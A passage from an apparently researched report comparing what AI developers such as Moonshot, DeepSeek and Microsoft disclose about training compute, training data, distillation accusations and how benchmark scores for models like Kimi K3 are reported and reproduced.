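| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2 | 32.6 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
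| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

Kimi K3 is not in the table because its training token count, D, is unavailable. Moonshot AI gives no token count in the launch post or in the abstract of the technical report. Rots, genaiassembling and ArXivIQ repeat dozens of figures from the full report but no token total, so the report probably doesn't include one. Training K3 would have taken about 0.6 × 10²⁴ operations per trillion tokens. If Moonshot used as many tokens as for K2, the total is 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, and if it used as many as DeepSeek did for V4-Pro, the total is 21 × 10²⁴. The compute is therefore uncertain by a factor of two or more, even though N is known exactly from the weights.

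### How DeepSeek-V3's figures check each other

In its technical report for V3, DeepSeek stated that the model has 37 billion active parameters and that pre-training used 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.664 million GPU-hours on H800 chips (one GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour). Outsiders can confirm only the parameter count, but they can check whether the three numbers are consistent, because the parameters and tokens roughly determine how much computation pre-training needs, and a chip can do only a limited amount in an hour.

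The formula gives 3.29 × 10²⁴ operations, and 2.664 million hours are 9.59 × 10⁹ seconds. Each chip must therefore have managed

3.29 × 10²⁴ ÷ 9.59 × 10⁹ ≈ 343 trillion operations per second

An H800 can do at most about 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, so DeepSeek got roughly 35% of the peak. The true share was a little higher, since the formula omits part of the attention computation. Large training runs typically reach about this share. Meta's July 2024 figures for Llama 3.1 405B (15.6 trillion tokens and 30.84 million hours on chips with the same peak) also give about 35%.

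The result is good evidence that DeepSeek did not understate its hours several times over. A claim of half a million hours would have implied that the chips ran at 185% of their 16-bit peak. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which the peak is twice as high, but even 92% of that peak would not be credible. A developer could still pass this check by misstating tokens and hours in the same proportion. DeepSeek also reported 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, but this is not independent evidence, because multiplying it by the 14.8 trillion training tokens gives the same 2.664 million hours.

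Readers can't do the same check for Kimi K2, because Moonshot discloses the type of chip and the number of training tokens but not the chip-hours. Training K2 at DeepSeek's speed would have taken about 2.5 million chip-hours. The real number was probably higher, because Moonshot avoided faster 8-bit arithmetic for fear of harming the model.

### What the $5.576 million and $294,000 figures cover

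DeepSeek estimated V3's training cost from its GPU hours by assuming that an H800 rents for $2 an hour. It did the same for R1, the reasoning model it built on V3, in the version of the R1 paper published in *Nature* in September 2025.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extending the context | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
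| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating training examples for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **R1 total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

DeepSeek wrote in the V3 report that its total left out earlier research and trial experiments. The total also leaves out salaries and data. DeepSeek trained V3 partly on examples generated by an early R1-type model, and the 5,000 hours of post-training apparently don't include training that model. The R1 total covers only the steps added to a finished V3 base model. Training R1 from scratch would also mean paying for most of V3, for a total nearer $5.9 million.

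The dispute began in January 2025, when DeepSeek's chatbot became popular worldwide and many commentators took $5.6 million to be the cost of R1, or of everything the company had done. NVIDIA lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day, as investors wondered whether AI still needed so many chips. SemiAnalysis replied that DeepSeek had probably spent well over a billion dollars on servers and had access to around 50,000 chips of the H800's generation, far more than the 2,048 used to pre-train V3.

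These numbers are compatible. One is the assumed cost of renting hardware for a single successful run, and the other is the estimated price of a fleet that also serves customers and runs experiments. DeepSeek stated the main exclusion from the start, so the mistake was mostly made by people who repeated the rental figure without it. But that figure is a poor guide to what a newcomer would need, as the experiments behind Kimi K2 illustrate. To choose the number of experts and attention heads, Moonshot trained series of small models with up to about 10²¹ operations each, or 0.03% of the final run. One such model costs very little, but a laboratory trains a great many of them, along with larger trial models such as the one with 53 billion parameters, and some of these experiments produce nothing useful. Neither Moonshot nor DeepSeek has published a total for this work. The size of DeepSeek's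 fleet also remains an outside estimate, which can't be checked against the cost calculation for V3.

### Hours, reinforcement learning and energy in 2026

V4-Pro took about three times as much computation as V3, but DeepSeek's report gives no GPU-hours or cost in its sections on pre-training and post-training. The separate model card from DeepSeek (2026) omits even the token counts. At V3's training speed, V4-Pro would have needed about 7.9 million H800 hours, or $16 million at $2 an hour. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because V4 has a different design and DeepSeek may have trained it on other chips. Moonshot's launch post for K3 gives no hours or cost either, and the outside accounts of K3's technical report don't mention any.

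A.X K2's developers disclose more. They planned for about 70 days on 512 NVIDIA B200 chips (860,000 GPU-hours) and chose the model's size to fit that budget. A B200's 16-bit peak is about 2.3 times an H800's. If they also reached 35% of that peak, the budget would cover roughly 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations, enough to train a model with 33 billion active parameters on 12 trillion tokens. The 70 days is only a plan, though, and a run takes longer if it crashes or has to repeat a stretch.

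The compute used for reinforcement learning is harder to estimate because the formula for pre-training doesn't cover it. The model first generates each response, which takes about two operations per active parameter per token, and then learns from it, which takes about six. NVIDIA's settings give a rough upper limit. Eighty updates with 4,096 responses each make 327,680 responses, which would contain 43 billion tokens if every response ran to the maximum length. That is about as much computation as pre-training on 57 billion tokens, a tiny part of a modern run. Reinforcement learning may take a larger share of the hours than of the computation, since chips work less efficiently when they generate text one token at a time.

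This sum can't be done without the number of updates and the length of the responses, and the figures Moonshot and DeepSeek give instead don't replace them. K2's training system could run more than 10,000 sandboxes (isolated virtual computers where the model tries out code) at once. DeepSeek manages hundreds of thousands at once. K3 used 51.2 million over all of training and evaluation, according to genaiassembling. The K3 figure is a total, so it can't be compared with the other two. A sandbox may also last for a second or for hours.

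The gap matters most for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose post-training was larger by an undisclosed amount. Moonshot AI says that each increment of compute for reinforcement learning delivers "stable, predictable returns". On the company's internal test of long coding tasks, the score rose from 55.95% to 61.2%. Predicting returns requires at least two amounts of compute and their corresponding scores. Moonshot gives the scores but not the amounts, so no one else can judge whether doubling the effort again would be worth the money.

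Energy use is missing from K3's launch post, V4's model card, and the training sections of the K2 and V4 reports. Readers can estimate it when a developer gives GPU-hours and the chip type. V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours at the H800's rated 700 watts come to about 2 gigawatt-hours for the chips, excluding cooling and the rest of the servers. Meta's 2024 model card for the three Llama 3.1 models gave 39.3 million GPU-hours, a 700-watt chip rating, and estimated emissions equivalent to 11,390 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

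## What do developers disclose about training data?

Developers disclose less about training data than about architecture or training methods. They usually give a token count, name a few broad categories such as web pages and code, and describe how they cleaned the text, but don't list the sources.

### Four data passages compared

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the training data for the company's two open-weight models of August 2025 in three sentences. OpenAI trained the models on "trillions of tokens" of text, with a focus on science, mathematics, coding and general knowledge. It used filters from its earlier model GPT-4o to remove harmful material, especially about dangerous biology. The models' knowledge ends in June 2024.

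Moonshot's *Kimi K2* divides 15.5 trillion tokens into web text, code, mathematics and "knowledge", and refers readers to the report on an older model, Kimi K1.5, for most details of the data processing. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V4* similarly lists mathematics, code, web pages and long documents, with a preference for scientific papers and technical reports, and refers back to V3 for most of the processing details.

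Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a report on a reasoning model with about a trillion parameters, has several pages on data. The table compares what the four developers state in their main passages on pre-training data.

| | gpt-oss | Kimi K2 | DeepSeek-V4 | MAI-Thinking-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | "Trillions" | 15.5 trillion | Over 32 trillion | 30 trillion, plus 3.55 trillion in a later stage |
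| Sources | Not named | Not named | Not named | Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), GitHub and Wikipedia, but no data providers |
| Licences | No | No | No | In general terms |
| Personal data | No | No | No | Filtered |
| Cut-off date | June 2024 | No | No | Four dates, by type of source |
| Language mix | No | No | Multilingual, no shares | Multilingual, no shares |
| Human labour | No | No | No | Some manual labelling, no numbers |
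| Removal of test questions | No | No | No | Yes |

A "no" means that the information is missing from the passage, not that the developer neglected the matter. DeepSeek, for example, may well remove test questions from its data.

Microsoft gives four cut-off dates for its training data: June 2025 for code, September 2025 for web pages, December 2025 for web PDFs, and March 2026 for books and journals. A single date can be misleading, because the model's knowledge of programming would end at a different time from its knowledge of history.

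OpenAI's "trillions" of tokens covers a very wide range. The company says its larger model took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips. The model has 5.1 billion active parameters, so those hours would be enough for about 85 trillion tokens at 35% of peak speed, which DeepSeek reached with V3, or 24 trillion at 10%. Small, sparse models use chips less efficiently, and the hours may include reinforcement learning, so even the order of magnitude is uncertain.

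Statements about licences often cover only part of the data. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model from the software company JetBrains, describes the raw source code in the training data as "permissively licensed". The same data category includes Common Crawl web pages that contain code, which the report does not describe as permissively licensed.

These passages barely mention the people who label examples and write model answers. *A.X K2 Technical Report* names 20 people under data engineering and 18 under model engineering. Those counts give some idea of how much work the data takes, though data engineers aren't the same as hired annotators.

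Developers remove test questions from training data, a step called decontamination, because a model that saw the answers in training will score too well. Disclosing this step is informative only if they also state the rule they used. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes a fully open model whose developers delete any fine-tuning example that shares more than 50% of its 8-grams (runs of eight consecutive words or tokens) with a test question or its reference answer. A reader can work out from this rule that a lightly edited copy of a test question can stay in the data. A 30-word question contains 23 runs of eight words, and changing the 8th and 16th words breaks 16 of them, leaving an overlap of 7 in 23, or 30%.

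### Text written by models

Synthetic data is text that a model generates for training. Moonshot used it for K2 because good human text is scarce and repeating the same text too often leads a model to memorize it. Moonshot had a language model rewrite passages in varied styles, one short piece at a time, and then checked that the rewrites kept the original meaning. It tested three versions of an encyclopedia-style dataset on an early K2 by measuring accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

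| Training text | Passes through the data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 23.76% |
| Rewritten once | 10 | 27.39% |
| Rewritten ten times | 1 | 28.94% |

The amount of repetition was about the same each time, so the improvement came from the rewriting. Most of the improvement came from the first rewrite, which fits Moonshot's decision to rewrite each collection at most twice in the actual training run. In its account of this data, Moonshot doesn't name the model that did the rewriting or say how many of the 15.5 trillion tokens that model wrote.

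Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026) give quantities in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*. DatologyAI, a company that prepares training data, generated over 8 trillion tokens for the project, including about 6.5 trillion of reworded web text, 1 trillion in languages other than English and 0.8 trillion of code. If all of this went into the 20-trillion-token mix for the largest model, about 40% of the mix was synthetic. The report also lists 14 target languages besides English, but its section on pre-training data doesn't name the models that wrote the synthetic text. Sirovatka and colleagues argue that businesses benefit from open weights because they often need clarity about the origin and licensing of data. But weights don't provide that clarity, so a customer who wanted to know whose models wrote the synthetic text, and on what terms, would have to ask DatologyAI.

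In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek describes filtering out model-written text that adds little information, including the output of weaker models and poor machine translations. It regards this as "implicit duplication", since the text mostly rewords what the corpus already contains, and warns that it may do harm over a long training run.

Microsoft has some evidence that near-duplicates become a problem at scale, though its experiment didn't involve synthetic text. It compared a mixture heavy in science and mathematics with one that was about half code. In models with 5 billion active parameters, the science-heavy mixture did better at predicting unseen scientific text. With 23 billion active parameters and 20 trillion tokens, it did better at first, but the code-heavy mixture overtook it midway through training. Microsoft suspects the cause was two good but repetitive sources, which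 made up 11.8% of the science-heavy mixture and 0.3% of the other. If that's right, Moonshot's quiz results on an early checkpoint are weak evidence about a full run. Microsoft doesn't name the two sources, so other teams can't check whether they use them.

### The accusation that Moonshot distilled Claude

A developer can also train on the outputs of a competitor's model. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed about 3.4 million of these exchanges to Moonshot. That month, OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US House committee.

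The US government repeated the accusation on 22 July, six days after K3's launch. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote in a post quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026): "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable". Fable was Anthropic's leading model. According to Quartz (2026), Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had built an internal platform to distil American models on a large scale and had acquired restricted NVIDIA servers in Thailand.

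China's Ministry of Commerce gave the Chinese government's first direct answer in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated. The ministry rejected the accusation and argued that distillation is common in both countries. Kratsios would probably accept the second point, since he defended "legitimate" distillation as a way to make smaller, more efficient models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). The dispute is about permission, since Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using Claude's outputs to train competing models.

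Moonshot published K3's technical report five days after Kratsios's post. According to genaiassembling, Moonshot built all nine of K3's teacher models in-house. Moonshot could still have trained those teachers, or K3 itself in its first supervised stage, on text from Claude. In the distillation method Moonshot describes for K3, the teacher scores each token of the student's own answer. This requires access to the teacher's probabilities, and Claude's customers normally get only text. But text is enough for another kind of distillation, ordinary supervised training, in which the student learns to predict the teacher's answer token by token.

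Token counts wouldn't reveal this either. Assuming an average of 2,000 tokens each, the 3.4 million exchanges would total 6.8 billion tokens. That is about 0.04% of K2's pre-training data, but it would be a large collection for supervised fine-tuning.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers weak, indirect evidence that K3 was distilled from Claude. K3 is strong on general benchmarks, but it scored 32.2% on a test of developing software exploits, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%. Anthropic blocks advanced requests of this kind, so a dataset made from Claude's answers would contain few examples. But GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, scored even lower, at 24.4%, and Chinese models have trailed American ones in this field since early 2025. K3's developer may also have put less effort into exploits.

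DeepSeek responded to an earlier accusation during the peer review of its R1 paper in 2025, saying that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the web pages used to train the base model contained text from other companies' models. Any developer that trains on recent web pages faces the same problem.

### Could anyone verify a claim of no distillation?

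Microsoft states that it trained MAI-Thinking-1 "without distillation from third-party models". It used no synthetic text in pre-training, excluded sites such as Hugging Face that host machine-learning datasets, and started reinforcement learning without showing the model any worked reasoning. Microsoft says only that it made "an effort" to avoid and remove AI-written text that was already on the web.

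Microsoft used other companies' models to help select the training data. It used a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family to find groups of passages with similar meanings, then kept only a few passages from each group. It also used language models to judge quality and to extract text from some pages, though when extracting text they could only keep or delete existing words. The outside model wrote none of the training text, so none of this is distillation in the usual sense, but a claim of "no third-party distillation" does not rule out this kind of influence.

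Asking a model who made it would prove little about whether its developer deliberately copied another model's outputs. A model may call itself Claude or ChatGPT because its training data included conversations posted on the web. Statistical comparisons of outputs or weights can raise suspicion, but they can't easily show whether the developer copied the text deliberately or picked it up by accident.

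An auditor with access to the developer's records could verify more about the training data than an outsider can. In 2023, Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed a method in which the developer keeps the code, the training data in the order it was used, and regular saved copies of the weights, and commits to these records by publishing a short digital fingerprint. The auditor then repeats a chosen stretch of the run and checks that the result matches the next saved copy. DeepSeek's routines for repeating a run exactly would make this check stricter.

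Even a perfect replay would show only which text the developer used, not who wrote it. Microsoft buys some datasets from outside suppliers, and a contractor paid to write solutions could have copied them from a chatbot. To check this, an auditor would also need the suppliers' records and the logs of the companies whose models the contractors might have used. For now, the only evidence for Microsoft's claim is its own statement, and the same is true of Moonshot's claim about its nine teachers.

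### What researchers can do with open data

Some developers publish the data itself. For OLMo 3, released in November 2025, the Allen Institute for AI published its pre-training mixture of about 6 trillion tokens and the datasets for the later stages. The Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich, with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, trained Apertus on 15 trillion tokens in over a thousand languages and published the scripts for rebuilding the data from public sources. NVIDIA has released much of the data for its Nemotron models, but only data it has the right to redistribute. The *K2-Horizon* report (2026), which covers a family of open models unrelated to Moonshot's K2, has nearly 70 pages on data, with separate parts on public sources, the mixture and the removal of test questions.

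A researcher who has the training data can search it for a particular book, test question or home address and get a definite answer. Someone with only the weights can try to make the model recite the text, but if it doesn't, the text may still have been in the data. The Allen Institute's OLMoTrace tool automates such searches by matching phrases in a model's answer to identical phrases in its training data. A match shows that the model could have learned the phrase from that document, but not that the document caused the answer.

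Researchers can also remove part of the training data and train again to measure the effect. In 2025, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on public data with and without documents about dangerous biology. The filtered models still lacked knowledge of the subject after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such material, and filtering caused little loss of other abilities. OpenAI used a similar filter for gpt-oss, but in its description of the data it doesn't say how much text the filter removed or compare the model with an unfiltered one.

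Other teams can train on published data, and if they name it, readers can trace where it came from. *Motif 3* (2026), a report on a large language model, lists 13 Nemotron releases in the model's training data by name and version. NVIDIA's page for one of them, Nemotron-CC-v2, names a Qwen model as the author of its reworded text, so readers know which model wrote part of Motif 3's training data, which they don't know for K2.

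When developers describe their training data but don't release it, others who want to use it have to rebuild it. *DenseOn with the LateOn* (2026), which presents a set of search models, had to rebuild the training mixture of an earlier model, mGTE, whose developers had described their sources but not released the data. It replaced the mixture's old web portion with newer text. Its own published collection includes all 1.4 billion pairs of queries and documents with quality labels, not just the 665 million that passed its filters, so anyone who finds the filtering too strict can choose a different threshold.

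### Why developers withhold data

Microsoft says it withholds the full list of datasets and providers for "privacy, legal, safety, and competitive reasons", but it doesn't explain how each reason applies. The fully open projects provide a way to test these reasons.

Disclosing training data carries legal risk, which gives developers a reason to disclose less. In its February 2023 paper on the first LLaMA model, Meta disclosed that it had trained on Books3, a collection of pirated books. Authors who sued the company in July cited that disclosure. Later that month, Meta released Llama 2 and described its data only as a new mix of publicly available sources.

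Copyright is a better reason to withhold training text than to withhold a list of its sources. A company may be allowed to train on a document but not to republish it, as NVIDIA's policy implies. Naming a source doesn't republish its text, and European Union law already requires a public summary of training content. A developer that names no sources at all is mainly protecting itself against claims over the data it used.

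Apertus is evidence against the argument that clearing data costs too much. Its developers excluded pages from websites whose owners block AI crawlers, including pages collected years before the owners had objected. In 2025, Dongyang Fan and colleagues at EPFL tested the effect of such a policy on models with 1.5 billion parameters. General knowledge hardly suffered, but results in specialised fields such as biomedicine got worse when the training data also excluded major publishers. The test was small-scale, and a company that wants the publishers' material has to buy it. Microsoft's contracts with suppliers include confidentiality terms that could prevent it from naming them, but it could still publish the number of licensed tokens and their subjects.

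The competitive argument for withholding details is stronger. Microsoft chose its mixture from hundreds of sources after training several thousand small models, and a rival could copy a published mixture without repeating that work. The fully open projects don't show that a company that depends on selling its models can afford to publish this information. The Allen Institute is a non-profit, public institutions built Apertus, and NVIDIA sells the chips that users of its data will need. But competition can't explain why developers omit facts with little commercial value, such as a cut-off date or the rule for removing test questions.

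Privacy and safety can be good reasons not to publish raw text. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than a thousand verified links to images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, an open list of about 5 billion web images used to train image generators. The organisation behind the list withdrew it and published a cleaned version in August 2024. Publishing the list had helped spread the links, but the researchers could find them only because the list was public. A private dataset drawn from the same web pages could contain the same images, and outsiders would have no way to find out.

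## How are benchmark results reported, and can others reproduce them?

Developers usually report benchmark results in a long table, with the test conditions in footnotes. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Outsiders can rerun public benchmarks, and on four tests of Kimi K3 their scores came within four points of those Moonshot reported. Moonshot's comparisons with rival models are less reliable, because the models ran with different software, on different chips, and sometimes with safeguards that stopped them from finishing a task.

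### What a score depends on besides the model

The same model can get very different scores. These are all for K3 at its maximum reasoning effort:

| What changed | Test | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | DeepSWE (software engineering) | 67.3 and 67.5 |
| Handling of long texts | BrowseComp (web research) | 90.4 and 91.2 |
| Access to tools | Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 43.5 without, 56.0 with |
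| Access to Python | ZeroBench (visual puzzles) | 23.0 without, 41.0 with |
| Test version | τ³-Banking (customer service) | 33.4 in July, 46.0 later |
| Scoring rule and test version | Harvey LAB-AA (legal work) | 94.6 in July, 5.3 later |

A harness is the software that gives a model its tools, instructions and limits. The first four rows and the July scores come from Moonshot AI's model card. The testing firm Artificial Analysis produced both the July scores and the later ones, which come from its K3 page.

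In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) adopted a version of τ³-Banking that corrects grading errors, which probably explains most of K3's gain. For the legal test, the July score was the share of individual criteria that K3's work met. The current rule, set out in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, gives credit only for work that meets every criterion, and none if it contains a material hallucination. If a task had 50 criteria and K3 met each one independently with probability 0.946, it would meet them all with probability

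0.946⁵⁰ ≈ 0.06

So 94.6% and 5.3% could describe work of much the same quality.

Reasoning effort controls how long the model reasons before it answers. Moonshot reports K3's results at "max" effort. Artificial Analysis measured a 74-second wait before the answer began at that setting, compared with 6 seconds at "low". Customers who choose "low" shouldn't expect the scores Moonshot reports.

Moonshot AI gives two different values of top-p for some of K3's benchmark results. Top-p is a sampling setting that limits the model's choice of each token to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to p. The launch post gives a top-p of 1.0 for all K3 results, while the model card gives 0.95 for single-step tests such as GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Both documents report the same GPQA Diamond score, 93.5, so one of the top-p values is probably wrong.

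Scores also depend on how many attempts a model gets and how many must succeed. Most scores are pass@1, the average success rate of single attempts. ZeroBench uses pass@5, which counts a puzzle as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. A model with a 5% chance of solving each puzzle on each attempt would score 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. For a test of data analysis, Artificial Analysis uses the stricter pass^5, which requires all five attempts to succeed. A model with a 90% chance of success on each attempt would score 0.9⁵, or 59%.

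Small tests also leave a lot to chance. For a score p on n tasks, the standard error, a measure of how much the score depends on which tasks the test happens to include, is roughly

√(p(1 − p)/n)

Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work on a computer's command line, has 66 tasks. In the launch post for K3.1 Pro, Moonshot AI reports a score of 65.7%, "narrowly behind" Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. That 0.7-point difference is less than half a task, and the standard error is about 6 points. Even the 7.5-point lead over OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is only five tasks.

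Many tests need a judge to score free-form answers because no program can check them, and the judge is often another language model. When Artificial Analysis replaced the judges for three tests in August, most models' scores on its overall index changed by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points. The firm uses judges from three companies for its test of office work, to reduce any bias towards a judge's own model family.

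### The footnotes to Kimi K3's table

Moonshot AI compares K3 with five other models on the card. Some scores come from its own runs, and others from public leaderboards, testing firms, and posts by Anthropic, OpenAI and the developer of GLM-5.2. A single row often mixes several of these. The footnotes matter most for these tests:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | What differed |
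|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.3 | 88.0 | 88.8 | A different harness for each model |
| FrontierSWE | 81.2 | 86.6 | 71.3 | Moonshot ran K3 and Sol; Fable's score came from the test's website |
| SWE-Marathon | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 | Safeguards interrupted Fable on 35% of tasks |
| PostTrainBench | 36.6 | 41.4 | 34.6 | These three ran on H20 chips, the other three on H100s |
| Kimi Code Bench 2.0 | 72.9 | 76.9 | 64.8 | Safeguards affected 14 of Fable's 80 tasks and 10 of Sol's |
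| Agents' Last Exam | 28.3 | 25.7 | 29.6 | Fable ran at lower effort, with 40% of tasks marked as downgraded |

The H20 is a slower chip that NVIDIA designed for the Chinese market under US export rules. For SWE-Marathon, Moonshot recalibrated the speed targets and reference solutions of the tasks that use such chips, working from a version of the test that predated its final release. Running the official version therefore does not repeat Moonshot's experiment. In PostTrainBench, an agent trains a small model. If the time limit was the same on both chips, the H20 put K3, Fable and Sol at a disadvantage relative to the three models with H100 scores.

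Anthropic's safeguards made Fable hard to score. When Fable refused a request, the system passed it to the older Claude Opus 4.8, a switch known as a fallback. Moonshot concedes that fallbacks may have lowered Fable's SWE-Marathon score of 35%, but the size of the effect is unknown. Fallbacks interrupted 35% of the tasks. If all of those tasks failed, Fable solved 54% of the others (35 ÷ 0.65), well above K3's overall 42%. If they succeeded at Opus 4.8's overall rate of 40%, Fable solved only 32% of the others.

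Refusals could also explain GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on Kimi Code Bench. If its ten blocked tasks all scored zero, it averaged 74.1 on the other 70, slightly more than K3 averaged on all 80. K3 might also have averaged more on those 70 tasks, but Moonshot would have to publish results for each task to show whether it did. Counting refusals as failures is fair for a customer whose work triggers the safeguards, but not for a comparison of ability. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers switched off the American models' safeguards.

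The card discloses more than the launch post of eleven days earlier, which omits both the H20 chips and the 35% fallback rate. Some scores also changed. In the launch post, Moonshot AI gave Fable 84.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, 3.7 points behind K3, but on the card K3 leads by 0.3 points. K3's own score on Toolathlon-Verified, a test of tool use, rose from 73.2 to 76.5, which moved it from fifth of six models to second. The card explains neither change.

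For K3.1 Pro, Moonshot again mixed its own runs with scores from other sources, according to Maier. It ran its model mostly in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness. On a test of questions about office documents, it gave zero to runs in which rival models looked up the reference answers online. Maier calls the rule reasonable but notes that Moonshot applied it to its competitors. On ProgramBench, Moonshot replaced the raw score with a pass mark it chose itself, so K3.1 Pro's figure can't be compared with the 77.8 it reported for K3.

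### When the harness matters

Moonshot ran K3 on DeepSWE in its own harness, Kimi Code, and got 67.5. The test's official leaderboard lists 67.3 for K3 with mini-SWE-agent, a much simpler program. On Kimi Code Bench, K3 did slightly better in Anthropic's Claude Code (73.7) than in Kimi Code (72.9). These results suggest that using its own harness didn't give Moonshot an unfair advantage on coding tests.

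Older models depended on the harness much more. In 2024, John Yang, Carlos Jimenez and colleagues at Princeton tested GPT-4 Turbo on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems. It solved 11% with an ordinary command line and 18% with SWE-agent, their harness with commands designed for a language model. It solved under 3% when it had to propose a fix in one go from files picked by a search program. Newer models have had a lot of training on command lines, which may be why a simple harness is now enough for them.

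A harness can still lower a model's score by mishandling its output. Moonshot AI trained K3 with its own earlier reasoning in the input, and warns that output quality may become "highly unstable" if the harness doesn't pass all of that reasoning back. A tester who missed this warning could get a poor score even with a correct copy of the weights. Developers also don't always make clear which harness they used. On Hugging Face, a user of the earlier Kimi K2.5 asked whether Moonshot's evaluation had used mini-SWE-agent.

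Test conditions may have greatly affected recent scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Artificial Analysis measured K3 at 12.6%, while Moonshot reports 65.7% for K3.1 Pro, which has the same base model. On Moonshot's internal test of long coding tasks, the two models are only about 5 points apart. Extra training on command-line tasks could explain much of the fivefold difference on Terminal-Bench, but so could differences in the harness or time limits. Separating these effects would require running both models under the same conditions.

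### In-house benchmarks

Moonshot's launch table for K3 included three of the company's own tests: Kimi Code Bench 2.0, DECK-Bench and PerceptionBench. Outsiders can't rerun an in-house test unless the developer publishes the tasks and the scoring code. They also can't tell whether the developer selected tasks that suit its model, or used the test to guide training.

The results don't look rigged, since a rival came first on all three tests. Fable led on Kimi Code Bench, and GPT-5.6 Sol led on the other two. But the results are hard to use for tracking progress because Moonshot replaces the tests. K3 scored 72.9 on Kimi Code Bench 2.0, but its score of 55.95 in the later comparison with K3.1 Pro comes from the long tasks in version 3.0. Moonshot also reports that K3.1 Pro cut the rate of false claims on an internal test from 23.4% to 8.3%. Maier notes the company's warning that the prompts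 were deliberately difficult and that these aren't everyday error rates.

Keeping a test private stops developers from training on its questions if they haven't seen them, and the results are easier to trust when the tester doesn't develop models. AutomationBench, which tests office automation, has both public and private tasks. In Moonshot's table, K3 came first among six models on the 600 public tasks, with 30.8. Artificial Analysis (2026), in its first results for K3, also ranked it first on a private set, with 53%. The two scores follow different rules, but the matching rank is good evidence that K3 hadn't simply learned the public tasks.

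### The Llama 4 episode

Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025 and announced a score of 1,417 on LMArena, which put the model second. LMArena is a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. It turns the votes into ratings on the Elo scale, originally from chess, on which a model rated R_A should beat one rated R_B with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

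The rating belonged to an "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned for conversation and did not release. Meta used that phrase in the announcement, but many readers thought the score was for the model they could download. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was a customized model. It published more than 2,000 of the comparisons so people could see what voters had preferred, and added the released version to the leaderboard, where it ranked 32nd.

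LMArena also said it would update its policies to support fair, reproducible evaluation. Later that month, Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before the release. This can inflate a score even if the variants are equally good, because the highest of their 27 scores will, on average, be about two standard errors above their true level. LMArena disputed parts of the analysis and replied that any developer could test models before release and that new votes correct early scores that are too high by chance. In January 2026, Yann LeCun, who had recently left as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results.

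The problem was easy to expose because the weights were public and LMArena could run the released model itself. The same question arises whenever a model appears on a leaderboard before its weights are out, as K3 did. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*, K3 took first place for website design in Code Arena, which also ranks models by human preference. K3 scored 1,679 points to Fable's 1,631, which on the usual scale means people would prefer K3's work about 57% of the time.

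### What independent reruns found

Moonshot published its K3 scores for four tests in its launch post before any outside results appeared, so it can't have copied them from Artificial Analysis.

| Test | Moonshot | Artificial Analysis | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 93.5 | 93.5 | 0.0 |
| MMMU-Pro (questions with images) | 81.6 | 81 | −0.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 43.5 | 46.9 | +3.4 |
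| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.3 | 85.0 | −3.3 |

Moonshot's reported score on Humanity's Last Exam is lower than the independent score from Artificial Analysis, so Moonshot wasn't inflating it. The difference may come from the model used to judge the answers. Artificial Analysis switched its judge for this exam from GPT-4o to GPT-5.6 Luna in August, and Moonshot doesn't name a judge for it in the launch post.

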